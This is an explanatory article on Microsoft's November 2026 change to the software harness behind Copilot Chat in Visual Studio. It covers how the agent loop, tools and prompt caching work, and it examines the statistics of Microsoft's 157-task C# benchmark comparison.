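# Microsoft's November 2026 Upgrade of Copilot in Visual Studio

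## What Microsoft changed in Copilot for Visual Studio

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant for programmers, and Visual Studio is Microsoft's main program for writing Windows software. In Copilot Chat, a window inside Visual Studio, developers ask Copilot questions or give it work to do. On 10 November 2026 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, announced that it had replaced the software that runs this window but kept the same AI models. Starting with version 18.12 of Visual Studio 2026, Copilot Chat runs by default on GitHub's Copilot SDK, a software development kit (a package of ready-made code for other programs to build on). *Copilot in Visual Studio Just Got a Major Upgrade* (Abo Sheasha, 2026) summarizes the change as "same models, more tasks solved, new ways to work". In Microsoft's own test, the new version solved 124 of 157 programming tasks and the old one solved 103, both using the model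 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two days later, Sean Endicott's Windows Central article *Microsoft upgrades Copilot for Visual Studio to reduce AI coding mistakes* presented the same change as a way to save developers time. The test supports that claim only if a better score means developers spend less time checking and repairing the AI's work.

### Visual Studio, Copilot and the model behind them

Visual Studio is an integrated development environment, or IDE, which puts the tools for developing a program in one place. Developers use it to write instructions in a programming language, translate them into a form the computer can run, and look for faults, or bugs. Tests, which are short programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should, help them find bugs. People use Visual Studio mainly for C# (pronounced "C sharp"), C++ and .NET, Microsoft's platform for programs in C# and related languages.

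Despite its name, Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is a different product from Visual Studio. It is a lighter editor with its own version numbers and release dates. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142* came out on 14 October 2026, with downloads for Windows, macOS and Linux. VS Code already ran on the technology that Visual Studio adopted in November, as did the GitHub Copilot app and the Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that developers operate by typing commands in a text window.

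As a developer types in Visual Studio, Copilot suggests the next piece of code in gray text, according to Microsoft's introductory guide. Developers can also ask Copilot Chat for help in ordinary language. Microsoft's *What is the GitHub Copilot Chat experience for Visual Studio?* lists explanations of programming concepts, test cases and debugging among its uses. A picture in Abo Sheasha's announcement shows one such request. Customers of an online shop complain that items stay in their basket after they place an order, and the developer asks where the program empties the basket after checkout. Copilot traces the order through three parts of the program and links to the relevant code.

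A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, writes such an answer. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself. Other software, which developers call the harness, has to pass it the relevant code, carry out the actions it requests and return the results. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results as it goes.

Microsoft replaced the harness. A developer who chooses GPT-5.6 Sol both before and after the update gets the same model, but the text sent to the model and the tools it can use may differ.

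### From agent mode to the Copilot SDK

Visual Studio had a Copilot agent well before November 2026. In May 2025, GitHub released "agent mode" as a public preview in Visual Studio 17.14, part of the product's previous generation. Until then, Copilot had mostly answered questions and made the edits developers requested. In agent mode, it could also find and fix errors in its own work, propose commands for the developer to approve, and keep revising its output until it had finished the request. At first, developers had to enable the feature in the settings.

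Within weeks, agent mode was on by default, as GitHub's *Agent mode is now generally available with MCP tools support* announced on 17 June 2025. A developer could switch the "Ask" button in the chat window to "Agent" and give Copilot a goal that required changes across several files. The May release had also brought support for the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that lets an agent reach outside tools and data such as logs and test results. It too was off at first, and GitHub planned to turn it on by default in June together with agent mode. The November 2026 upgrade therefore replaced one agent with another. Comparing the two can help show how good their harnesses are, but not whether an agent is better than an ordinary chatbot.

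Microsoft released Visual Studio 2026 on 11 November 2025. In *Visual Studio 2026 is here* (2025), it reported that it had fixed over 5,000 user-reported bugs in the preceding year. Later that month, Microsoft (2025) explained that Visual Studio would now get new features every month instead of every quarter, and a new version each November. The November 2026 update is numbered 18.12 because Visual Studio 2026 is version 18 of the product and this was its twelfth monthly update.

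Neowin's *Microsoft is focusing on making AI more reliable in Visual Studio 2026* (2026) reported on Microsoft's plans for February 2026, which opened with the words "reliability is the priority this month". Microsoft intended to improve how agents recover from failures, show better progress indicators during long operations, and collect better diagnostic records. It also planned to limit the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once, to reduce unexpected behaviour. The plans also included an experiment to better integrate the Copilot CLI into Visual Studio's Copilot.

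That experiment looks like the start of the November change, since the CLI runs on the Copilot SDK, but this link is an inference. Neowin cautioned that the list recorded commitments to work on something and set no delivery dates. The list shows where Microsoft saw room for improvement in the old agent. Most of the items concern the software around the model, and none would have required a more capable model.

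The rebuilt agent became available to ordinary users as an option in July 2026. Mark Downie, a principal product manager, introduced it on 28 July in Microsoft's *Visual Studio July Update* (2026). Developers could select "Agent (Preview)" from the list of agents at the bottom of the chat window, where it was listed above the existing entries for asking questions, planning, debugging and other work. Downie gave two reasons for the new agent. It was meant to "get more tasks right the first time", with fewer corrections from the developer, and Copilot users had asked for the assistant to behave more consistently across Microsoft's products so that they could start work in one and finish it in another.

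On the same day, Abo Sheasha gave a conference talk on the subject, *The New Brain Behind Copilot in Visual Studio* (2026). The programme entry describes agent mode as "rebuilt" on the GitHub Copilot SDK and the talk as explaining "how we know the new one is better". Microsoft was already treating it as established that the new agent was better more than three months before it published the figures for the 157 tasks.

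Between the preview and the switch to default, Microsoft also gave developers more control over the models. In its August summary, GitHub (2026) announced a setting for how much "thinking effort" a model puts into a request, with low, medium and high options on models that support it. In its September summary, GitHub (2026) described a preview feature called Bring Your Own Model, which lets developers connect models from their own deployments. These additions complicate any personal before-and-after comparison. Someone who raised the effort setting in September and received the new harness in November will have trouble telling which change improved the results.

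In the last step before November, Microsoft renamed the GitHub Copilot harness the Microsoft Copilot harness on 28 October 2026. Microsoft (2026) cited the harness's "broader role across Microsoft" and told users of Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents, that their existing agents would keep the same capabilities and billing. The SDK's name also changed. Collier (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry*, noted the same day that the renamed harness builds on what people had known as the GitHub Copilot SDK. The "GitHub Copilot SDK" that Downie wrote about in July is therefore the same software as the "Microsoft Copilot SDK" that Abo Sheasha wrote about in November.

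The new name followed from a decision to use one harness in many products. Nopanen (2026) writes in *Microsoft Copilot harness across Foundry and Copilot Studio* that GitHub's engineers built the harness and Microsoft then adopted it across the company. For Nopanen, the point is to keep the harness stable while letting customers change models at will. New models appear every few months, and a company that ties its surrounding software to one of them has to rework that software each time. An improvement to a shared harness also reaches every product that uses it. Presumably a fault would too, so changes that GitHub makes with other products in mind could affect Visual Studio's users.

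### Who gets the new version

Abo Sheasha announced that the new chat is on by default. Two weeks later, on 24 November, Downie (2026) wrote in *Visual Studio November Update* that the new Copilot Chat "is now on by default for eligible accounts", but further down the same post he repeated the statement without that condition. *Microsoft publie la mise à jour de novembre de Visual Studio 2026*, on the French developers' site Developpez.com, included the condition as "comptes éligibles".

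The phrase might refer to people on certain Copilot plans, company accounts whose administrators have allowed the feature, or the first groups in a gradual release, so it is unclear who had the new harness at the end of November. Having version 18.12 does not by itself mean that a developer is running the new chat, and anyone collecting users' opinions of "the November version" cannot assume that all of those users had it.

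"On by default" also leaves unclear whether users can return to the old chat. A default is usually a setting the user can change, and in the July preview users chose explicitly from a list. But the phrase would also fit an update in which eligible users no longer have to opt in and can't go back. The difference matters to teams that have built habits or written instructions around the old agent's behaviour, and to anyone who wants to repeat Microsoft's comparison, which requires both versions.

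### Microsoft's claim and the headline

Abo Sheasha's central claim is that the new version outperformed the old one with every model Microsoft tested, resolving up to 21 more tasks. She also wrote that the answers are shorter and more focused, that developers can redirect Copilot in the middle of a task, and that the chat now shows what each request costs.

Endicott's headline in Windows Central described the upgrade differently, as one "to reduce AI coding mistakes and save developer time". His article reports the test results correctly, but the claim about saved time is his own inference. He argued that developers judge an AI tool by whether it saves time, and that an almost useful answer often costs them several minutes of rewriting the request, correcting errors or rechecking facts. He wrote that Copilot could save developers a good deal of time if it got more of its work right on the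 first try, but the headline leaves out that condition.

Other coverage stayed closer to the announcement. *Microsoft apporte une mise à jour majeure de Copilot Chat*, also on Developpez.com, reported a new engine and up to 21 additional tasks, and its summary does not mention mistakes or time.

Endicott's reading does have some basis, though. In July, Downie described the idea behind the new agent as getting tasks right the first time, which comes close to promising fewer mistakes. Two days later, GitHub (2026) stated this aim as fact, writing that the agent "gets more tasks right the first time with less back-and-forth". Downie was more careful about time than Endicott or GitHub. He wrote that because the responses are shorter, developers spend less time reading and "more time reviewing the actual change". Reviewing a change means checking the AI's work, so developers could spend their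 time as Downie described and still finish no earlier than before.

In the popular version of the story, the new harness solves more tasks, so Copilot makes fewer mistakes, and developers therefore spend less time fixing them. Microsoft's test bears directly on the first claim, but each of the two inferences needs its own support.

In Microsoft's evaluation, a task counts as resolved when the tests that failed before now pass and no test that passed before has broken. Code can meet that standard and still contain an error that no test covers. An unresolved task may end with Copilot reporting that it could not find the bug, which is a nuisance, or confidently presenting a fix that does not work, which is a mistake. Fewer mistakes are likely when Copilot resolves more tasks, but the count of resolved tasks does not show how many fewer or of what kind.

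The time lost to mistakes depends on how long each one takes to find and fix, as well as how many there are. Ten errors that stop a program from starting may take a developer less time to deal with than one that corrupts a customer's records unnoticed for a month. The time lost also depends on how people use the assistant, since those who trust it more may give it harder work or check it less closely.

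Abo Sheasha's post contains one story about the developer's own work. A user had reported that Copilot's chat window cut off long answer choices. Her team asked both the old and new versions of Copilot to help reproduce the bug, which is normally the first step in fixing one. The old version listed steps for a person to carry out. The new one reproduced the bug itself, in the chat window it was running in. The better harness clearly saved someone work here, but this is a single case chosen by the product's maker, and the work saved was the tedious reproduction of a human-made bug, not the repair of a mistake by the AI.

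## How the software around the model works

When Copilot opens a file or runs a test in Visual Studio, the harness does so at the model's request. Abo Sheasha defines the harness as "everything around the model that turns text into real work" and says it controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, what it remembers and what it may touch. *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry Agent Service* (Hollan, 2026) gives a similar list for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. It adds a place to run code and a loop that keeps the model and its tools working together over many steps.

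### The model, the harness, the SDK and the chat window

A developer types a request to Copilot in Visual Studio's chat window, which later displays the answer. The SDK passes the request from Visual Studio to the harness. The harness builds a much longer text around the request and sends it to the model, which usually runs in a distant data centre.

*The agent loop*, part of GitHub's public documentation for the SDK, describes the SDK as a transport layer that carries messages but doesn't control the agent's work. The Copilot CLI, a command-line program, does that work in the background. The docs.rs reference page *github-copilot-sdk 1.0.28* shows the same arrangement, in which the SDK starts and stops the CLI for another application. If Visual Studio uses the SDK in this standard way, its users run the CLI even if they have never typed a command into it.

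Other sources use these terms differently. GitHub described the harness in July as a component of the SDK, and Microsoft's *What is the GitHub Copilot SDK?* lists the agent's working loop among the SDK's features. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls the harness the "Copilot runtime". Only the names differ, and a company that adopts the SDK gets both the harness and the code for communicating with it.

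An application can also add its own tools. Microsoft's example is `lookupCustomer`, which the model can call when it needs a customer's details. Similarly, Visual Studio could give the shared harness access to its debugger or its analysis of C# code. Two products that use the same harness may therefore perform differently, and a result from the Copilot CLI may not hold in Visual Studio.

The harness is still changing. On 17 November, a week after the Visual Studio announcement, Nikoletich and Sanderson (2026) reported in *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* that the harness is no longer designed to have a machine to itself. Until then, a company running many agents on its servers had to put each session in a separate container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. The change probably matters little to Visual Studio's users, because the old design suits a desktop program whose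 agent works on the developer's own files.

### What the harness does for the model

The most detailed public account of these jobs is *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026), which described VS Code in May, six months before Visual Studio's switch. Microsoft says the two products now run on the same technology, so the account is a good guide to the general design, but Visual Studio's tools, limits and instructions may differ in detail.

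Before each call to the model, the harness builds the prompt, which is the full text the model receives. In VS Code, the prompt includes the developer's request and general instructions on how to behave, known as the system prompt. It also includes an outline of the project, the earlier conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, any standing instructions from the developer's team, and notes from past sessions. A large program can contain millions of lines of code, far more than fits in a context window, so the harness has to leave most of it out. The model can use the omitted code only if it retrieves it with a tool call.

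The harness also gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that sets the format for calling the tool. VS Code's list includes tools for reading and changing files, searching the project and running commands. The list can vary between requests because developers can switch tools off, outside services can add tools through MCP, and a custom agent may have access to only a few tools.

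To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request. For example, `{"name": "run_in_terminal", "arguments": {"command": "dotnet test"}}` is a request to run a C# project's tests. The harness checks that the request fits the schema and, for some tools, requires the developer's approval. It then runs the command, handles any failure and puts the output into the next prompt.

In a long task, the accumulated text can outgrow the context window. VS Code's harness then summarizes the earlier part of the work so that the model can continue. Summaries lose detail. If a developer said at the start not to change the database and the summary leaves this out, the model no longer has the instruction.

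The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so any lasting memory also has to come from the harness. When the Copilot CLI became generally available in February 2026, GitHub (2026) listed two kinds of memory. Copilot can save the conventions and preferences it learns about a codebase, and it can answer questions about work from earlier sessions.

The harness can also start subagents, each of which takes on a limited part of the task while the main agent coordinates the result. A subagent might read fifty files to find one relevant method and report only the method's location, which leaves more room in the main agent's context window. GitHub (2026) also documents a "fleet mode", in which several subagents work in parallel.

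### From a request to passing tests

The agent loop ties these jobs together. In VS Code it runs as follows:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the instructions, the request and everything that has happened so far.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns text, tool calls or both.
4. The harness runs the tools the model asked for and records the results.
5. If the model asked for any tools, the harness goes back to step 1. If not, the model's text becomes the answer.

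Kasper calls one pass through these steps a round and calls the whole exchange, from the developer's message to the final answer, a turn. GitHub's SDK documentation uses "turn" for a single pass, so a "per turn" figure may refer to either.

An invented example shows the loop at work. A car park charges $3 for every hour or part of an hour. A customer who stays 61 minutes should pay $6, but the program charges $3. This C# method contains the bug:

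```csharp
decimal Charge(DateTime entry, DateTime exit)
{
    int hours = (int)(exit - entry).TotalHours;
    return hours * 3.00m;
}
```

The method calculates the stay as about 1.02 hours, and `(int)` then drops everything after the decimal point. Of the project's two tests, the one that checks for a $6 charge at 61 minutes fails, and the one that checks for a $3 charge at exactly 60 minutes passes. The developer asks Copilot to find out why a 61-minute stay costs too little and to fix the bug.

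| Round | What the harness adds to the prompt | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instructions, the tool list, an outline of the project and the request | A call to search the project for the code that calculates charges |
| 2 | The names of two files, one with the method and one with the tests | Calls to read both files |
| 3 | The contents of both files | A call to edit the method so that it adds 1 to `hours` |
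| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | A call to run the tests |
| 5 | A log in which the 61-minute test passes and the 60-minute test fails, with $6 instead of $3 | A call to replace the calculation with `(int)Math.Ceiling((exit - entry).TotalHours)`, which rounds up |
| 6 | Confirmation of the edit | A call to run the tests |
| 7 | A log in which both tests pass | A short explanation of the fix, with no tool call |

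The model also receives everything from the earlier rounds each time. The whole exchange takes seven rounds but only one turn.

In round 3 the model made a mistake by adding an hour, which corrected the charge for 61 minutes but overcharged anyone who stayed exactly 60. The model could correct this because the harness ran both tests and returned the failure. The developer sees only the final, correct version. A better harness can therefore reduce the number of mistakes that reach developers, even if the model makes just as many.

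Here the model ended the loop by answering without a tool call, but the harness can also end it. VS Code's harness limits the number of tool calls and checks between rounds whether the developer has cancelled the request. Developers can also add "stop hooks", small programs that check the state of the work and either let the agent finish or make it continue.

An agent can stop before it has finished its task. According to GitHub, the Copilot harness always sends a signal when the loop ends, but it reports the task as complete only if the model has explicitly marked it complete. In autopilot mode, where Copilot works without waiting for a person, the harness prompts the model to continue if it stops without marking the task complete. The harness doesn't do this in ordinary chat, so the developer has to judge whether the work is finished.

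### Errors that begin in the harness

A harness can also cause errors that the model would not otherwise make. Suppose the program that prints the car park's receipts has its own copy of the calculation, and the search in round 1 misses that file. The model fixes only the copy that the search found, so both tests pass but the receipts are still wrong.

A shortened test log could do similar damage. A large project's log can run to thousands of lines. If the harness keeps only the beginning and the 60-minute failure comes near the end, the model in round 5 won't receive the failure and could reasonably report success even though the repair is wrong.

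GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports this kind of trouble in a test of RTK, a utility that shortens command output before an agent reads it. When the missing text mattered, the model sometimes reopened the full output or ran the command again. On average, tasks took longer and used more tokens, although the agent completed about as many as without RTK. Early versions of GitHub's own output compressor did worse, since they also reduced the share of tasks the agent solved.

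In response, GitHub made the compressor more selective. The final version leaves source code unchanged and regroups search results without dropping any. It shortens repetitive install, build and test logs only when the savings are large, and the agent can still retrieve the full text. GitHub found no statistically significant drop in task success with this version. The early failures are stronger evidence that the harness affects correctness, because task success fell when GitHub changed how much of the output the model received.

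A tool's description can also mislead the model. For example, a test tool might run the last compiled version of the program without compiling the new code, and its description might omit this. After the correct edit in round 5, the tests would still report the original 61-minute failure. The model might then treat its repair as a failure and rewrite sound code.

The loop may also stop too early. A low limit on tool calls could end the work after round 4, leaving the wrong repair in the file and no test result in the prompt. Or the model might write that it will run the tests but leave out the tool call. Under the loop's basic rule, the harness would treat that sentence as the final answer.

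Badly worded instructions can change an agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to spot. GitHub used Copilot to cut the instructions for launching subagents by about half. The shorter text turned cautious advice about parallel work into a fixed rule, and agents that could have worked at the same time ran one after another. GitHub's offline tests missed the problem, and GitHub found it only in an experiment with users. It then replaced the rule with a sentence that let the model decide, and wrote a test for the behaviour.

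A developer would probably blame the AI for any of these failures, because the chat window shows only the result. Better software around the model could prevent them, but no published figures show how often they occurred in Visual Studio's old chat.

### Why models need different treatment

A harness that works well with one model may work badly with another. According to Kasper, VS Code gives Anthropic's Claude models an editing tool called `replace_string_in_file`, while OpenAI's GPT models get one called `apply_patch`. The Claude tool takes a passage from the file and its replacement, while the GPT tool takes a patch, which is a compact list of the lines to remove and add. Either tool could make the repair in the car park example, but models probably make fewer mistakes in the format that was most common in their training data.

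Google's Gemini models need reminders to call tools instead of describing what they would do with them. They also have problems when the history contains a tool call with no matching result, so the harness has to make sure no unmatched calls remain.

System prompts also differ between models, even those from the same company. At the time of Kasper's post, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 4.5 and Claude Opus each received a different one. Some models do best with brief instructions, while others need long, highly structured ones to stay on task. Model makers often give the VS Code team early versions of new models so the team can adjust the prompts, tool descriptions and loop before release.

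Because of this tuning, "same models" describes the upgrade less exactly than it seems to. Both versions of Copilot used GPT-5.6 Sol in Microsoft's test, but they may have given it different instructions and editing tools, so some of the improvement could come from a closer fit with that model. But tuning for that one model is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the new version also did better with every other model Microsoft tested.

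The shared harness supports more than 20 models, according to GitHub, and each one adds to the tuning work. Developers who connect their own model through Visual Studio's Bring Your Own Model feature may get less benefit from the new harness if nobody has tuned it for that model.

### Prompt caching and deferred tool loading

The harness sends the whole history in every round, so the model receives much of the same text repeatedly. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) explains how VS Code reduces the cost of this repetition, mainly through prompt caching. After processing a prompt, the company that runs the model keeps the results of its calculations for a while. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the company can reuse those results and process only the rest. Cached tokens can cost as little as a tenth of the normal price.

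Suppose the first prompt in the car park example has 20,000 tokens and each later round adds 1,000. Over seven rounds the harness sends 161,000 tokens. Only 26,000 of them are new, and with perfect caching the other 135,000 cost a tenth as much. The total price equals that of 39,500 full-price tokens, about a quarter of the price without caching.

Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so a harness should put stable material first and add new text at the end. By default, OpenAI's cache usually expires after five to ten minutes without a request. VS Code now sets it to last up to 24 hours with supported models, so it can last through a developer's lunch break. For Claude models, the harness has to mark up to four points where cached text should end. With these markers, about 94 percent of the input comes from the cache. Changing a model's thinking effort mid-session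 can force it to process everything again.

Tool definitions also take up space. A developer who has connected several outside services may have a long tool list, and VS Code used to send every definition in full with every request. With deferred tool loading, or "tool search", the model first receives little more than the names and descriptions of most tools, and loads a tool's full schema only when needed. The harness adds these schemas at the end of the prompt so that the cached beginning can still be reused.

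For Claude models, VS Code later moved the search for tools onto the developer's computer. The new search matches tools by meaning, so it can find a suitable one even when the tool's description shares no words with the model's query. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "user error rate" fell by 4 percent in a two-week rollout. Caldwell and U attribute the drop to better tool choices, but they don't define the rate, so it is hard to say how many coding mistakes the new search prevented.

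Other savings came from small fixes. For example, Copilot used to number every line of a file before showing it to the model, because earlier editing tools needed the numbers. Current tools don't, so GitHub removed the numbers. GitHub also changed the harness so that when a subagent or a long-running command finishes, the model receives the result along with the notice. Previously, it received only the notice and had to retrieve the result separately.

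| Change | Product and models | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cache for up to 24 hours | VS Code, GPT-5.4 | About 10 times the previous rate of cache use after pauses of 40 to 60 minutes (Caldwell and U) |
| Tool search | VS Code, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 9 and 11 percent fewer tokens per session for the median user (Caldwell and U) |
| Tool search | VS Code, Claude models | About 18 percent fewer tokens per session for the median user (Caldwell and U) |
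| One lasting connection to the model instead of repeated web requests | VS Code, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 14 and 12 percent less time per turn at the median (Caldwell and U) |
| No line numbers | Copilot CLI | About 3 percent lower daily model costs per user (GitHub) |
| Results delivered with the notice | Copilot CLI | About 2.3 percent lower token-related usage (GitHub) |

All of these figures come from VS Code or the Copilot CLI. Visual Studio should benefit from improvements in the shared harness, but how much depends on how people use it. For instance, a developer with few outside tools has little to gain from tool search. The figures also mostly measure cost and speed, but shorter prompts could improve the work too by leaving more of the context window for the task.

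### The port to Rust

In 2026 GitHub also rewrote the harness in Rust, a language that suits fast programs. The old version used TypeScript and ran on Node.js, a platform better known for web software. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the move to 800,000 lines of Rust. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Jovanović reports that coding agents wrote most of the new code, using about $120,000 worth of tokens.

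In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust version ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast inside the application that used it. Running it inside the application was still optional in early October. GitHub (2026) announced on 28 August that the Copilot CLI had moved to the Rust version. Visual Studio 18.12 came out more than two months later, so it presumably uses the Rust version too.

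Those speeds are only for the harness's work, which may be a small part of the developer's wait. If a task takes 60 seconds and the harness accounts for two of them, making the harness six times as fast saves less than two seconds. Most of the time goes to generating the model's output and running the commands it requests, such as compiling a program and running its tests. The port also gives little reason to expect more correct code, since a faithful translation sends the model the same prompts.

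### The old harness and the self-reproduced bug

Public information about the old Visual Studio harness consists mostly of lists of features. The old agent mode had tools and a working loop in 2025, and it gained more features while it was still the default. In August 2026, GitHub announced that organizations could publish their own custom agents, which Visual Studio would detect automatically. GitHub said the September update added a Git agent that could summarize a pull request (a set of changes that a developer proposes for a project) with links to the relevant comments and files.

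These announcements do not include the old harness's system prompts, tool descriptions, summary rules or limits on the loop. VS Code is easier to study because its source code is public and a debugging view shows the prompts and tool calls behind each request. Microsoft's plans for February 2026 offer some hints about Visual Studio, but they are weak evidence of what the software did by November.

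This lack of detail makes it hard to interpret Abo Sheasha's story about a bug that cut off answer choices. The new chat reproduced the bug in its own window, while the old one only listed steps.

For that to be possible, the new harness had to let the model display a question with answer choices. Copilot could then trigger the fault with a single tool call containing a very long answer, without controlling the mouse or keyboard. The prompt also had to contain enough information for the model to connect the bug report with the window it was writing to, perhaps a line in the system prompt that named the product. To check the result, the model would need a picture of the window, or a developer would have to look at the screen and confirm that the text was cut off.

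The old harness may have lacked the question tool or the information about its surroundings, or its instructions may have favoured explaining over acting. It may also have had everything it needed, and the difference may have been chance, since a model can respond to the same request in different ways. According to Abo Sheasha, the team made the request once in each version. To find the cause, Microsoft would have to repeat the request many times in both versions with the same model, then change one part at a time, for instance by adding the product's name to the old prompt.

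## The test on 157 C# tasks

Microsoft tested both the old and the new Copilot Chat on 157 tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. This test is stronger evidence than the story of the cut-off answer choices. According to Abo Sheasha, the .NET team built the benchmark from real issues (written bug reports or requests for changes) in real C# projects.

The benchmark covers several kinds of C# programming. It includes .NET Framework, the older, Windows-only form of Microsoft's platform, and .NET Core, the successor that also runs on Linux and macOS. Other tasks involve Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Aspire, a toolkit for applications made up of several cooperating services. The benchmark also includes desktop programs, some of which use WinForms, a 2002 toolkit for building windows and buttons. Abo Sheasha's results do not show how many tasks fall into each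 group, or whether the new version gained more in some than in others.

### When a task counts as resolved

Microsoft's scoring rule is the usual one for tests of this kind. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. Each task has some tests that fail until the issue is fixed and others that pass both before and after a correct fix. The model receives the issue text and the unrepaired code but not the tests, and its patch has to pass every test.

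Suppose a booking site accepts dates in the American style, and a customer complains that it rejects 31/12/2026. This method reads the dates:

```csharp
DateTime ReadDate(string text) =>
    DateTime.ParseExact(text, "MM/dd/yyyy", CultureInfo.InvariantCulture);
```

One possible patch changes the format to `"dd/MM/yyyy"`. Another keeps the American format and tries the day-first format if the American one doesn't fit.

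| Test | Original code | Patch with the day first only | Patch with both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 31/12/2026 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Accepts 12/31/2026 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Result for the task | | Unresolved | Resolved |

The day-first patch fixes the customer's complaint but fails for everyone who writes dates the American way, so the task stays unresolved. The patch that accepts both formats passes, but neither test covers 03/04/2026, which the patch will read as 4 March even when a European customer means 3 April.

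The rule's protection against new damage depends on how many tests already pass before the patch. *SWE-Sharp-Bench* (Mhatre, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 C# tasks from 17 projects, scored in the same way. The average number of already-passing tests per task was about 14 or lower in every project, and zero in three of them. For the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, the averages range from 23 to 658. If Microsoft's tasks resemble these C# tasks, a patch could break quite a lot and still pass.

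### 103 tasks against 124

Microsoft's two totals with GPT-5.6 Sol, 103 and 124 tasks out of 157, give several different headlines.

| Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| The resolution rate rose from 65.6 to 79.0 percent | 103 ÷ 157 and 124 ÷ 157 |
| The rate rose by 13.4 percentage points | 79.0 − 65.6 |
| Copilot solved 20 percent more tasks | 21 ÷ 103 |
| Copilot failed on 39 percent fewer tasks | 21 ÷ 54 |

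Windows Central used the 20 percent figure, which a hurried reader could take to mean 20 more tasks solved in every hundred. The actual number is about 13. A relative increase also depends heavily on the starting point. If the old version had solved only 10 tasks and the new one 31, the gain would still be 21 tasks, but the headline figure could have been 210 percent.

The drop in failures from 54 to 33 makes the upgrade look best and comes closest to measuring mistakes, but it counts all unresolved tasks equally. The failure rates are probably most useful to someone deciding whether to give Copilot a similar bug. They fell from about one task in three with the old version to about one in five with the new one.

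### Could chance explain the difference?

An agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time it runs. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran one early agent six times on a smaller version of SWE-bench. It scored between 17.3 and 18.7 percent each time, but solved 32.7 percent of the tasks at least once across the six runs. Luck must therefore explain some of the cases where only one version of Copilot solved a task.

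Because both versions attempted the same tasks, McNemar's test can be used to check how easily luck could produce a lead of 21 tasks. Tasks that both versions solved, or that neither did, don't help to decide which is better, so the test counts only those that one version solved and the other failed. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a fair coin toss, with heads for the new version and tails for the old. The test calculates how often such tosses would give either side a lead of 21 or more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used the same test to compare entries on the SWE-bench leaderboards.

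The calculation requires the number of tasks that only one version solved. Abo Sheasha's totals don't include that number, but they limit it. The new version failed on 33 tasks, so the old version alone solved at most 33. If it solved all 33, the new version alone solved 54, which makes 87 coin tosses. The typical gap between heads and tails in 87 tosses is about the square root of 87, or 9.3. A lead of 21 is 2.25 times as large, and the standard approximation gives a 2.4 percent probability of a gap at least that large. An exact count gives about 3 percent.

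| Case | Only the new version solved | Only the old version solved | Both solved | Neither solved | Chance of so large a gap between equally good versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to Microsoft | 54 | 33 | 70 | 0 | About 3 in 100 |
| Overlap typical of leading agents | 28 | 7 | 96 | 26 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Most favourable | 21 | 0 | 103 | 33 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5 percent before they take a difference seriously, and even the least favourable case meets that standard. That case is also unlikely, because at least one of the two versions would have to solve each task. The middle row uses a finding by Liu and colleagues that, among the best agents on SWE-bench Verified, the stronger of two typically solved 93.5 percent of the tasks the weaker one solved. Copilot's two versions share a model, so their successes may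 well overlap at least as much.

McNemar's test is not easy to pass. Liu and colleagues applied it to the 30 highest entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference between any of the 29 pairs of neighbours. Those neighbours typically differed by one task in 500, so their order on the leaderboard meant very little. Microsoft's gap was much larger, at 21 tasks in 157.

Studies of repeated runs support the same conclusion. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. If Copilot's results on each task vary as much as those in the study, the 6.0-point spread would grow to about 11 points on 157 tasks, which is still less than 13.4.

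*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same team's estimate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of all 500 tasks and a gain of 1 point takes about 36, so halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. By the same arithmetic, detecting a gain of 13 points takes only about 100 attempts for each version, fewer than Microsoft made.

There are two reasons for caution. First, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread on SWE-bench Verified may not hold elsewhere, and that a team should measure its own before calling a small difference an improvement. Second, the coin-toss calculation treats the tasks as unrelated. In SWE-Sharp-Bench, 41 of the 150 tasks come from one project, Avalonia, a toolkit for building user interfaces. If Microsoft's tasks cluster like this, one change in the harness, such as a better way of compiling one project,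 could change the results of a dozen tasks at once. The 157 tasks would then amount to fewer than 157 independent tests. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The best result among several models

Abo Sheasha's "up to 21 more tasks" covers every model Microsoft tested, and the gain with GPT-5.6 Sol is 21. The widely quoted figures are therefore for the largest of several gains, and the largest of several results tends to be partly luck.

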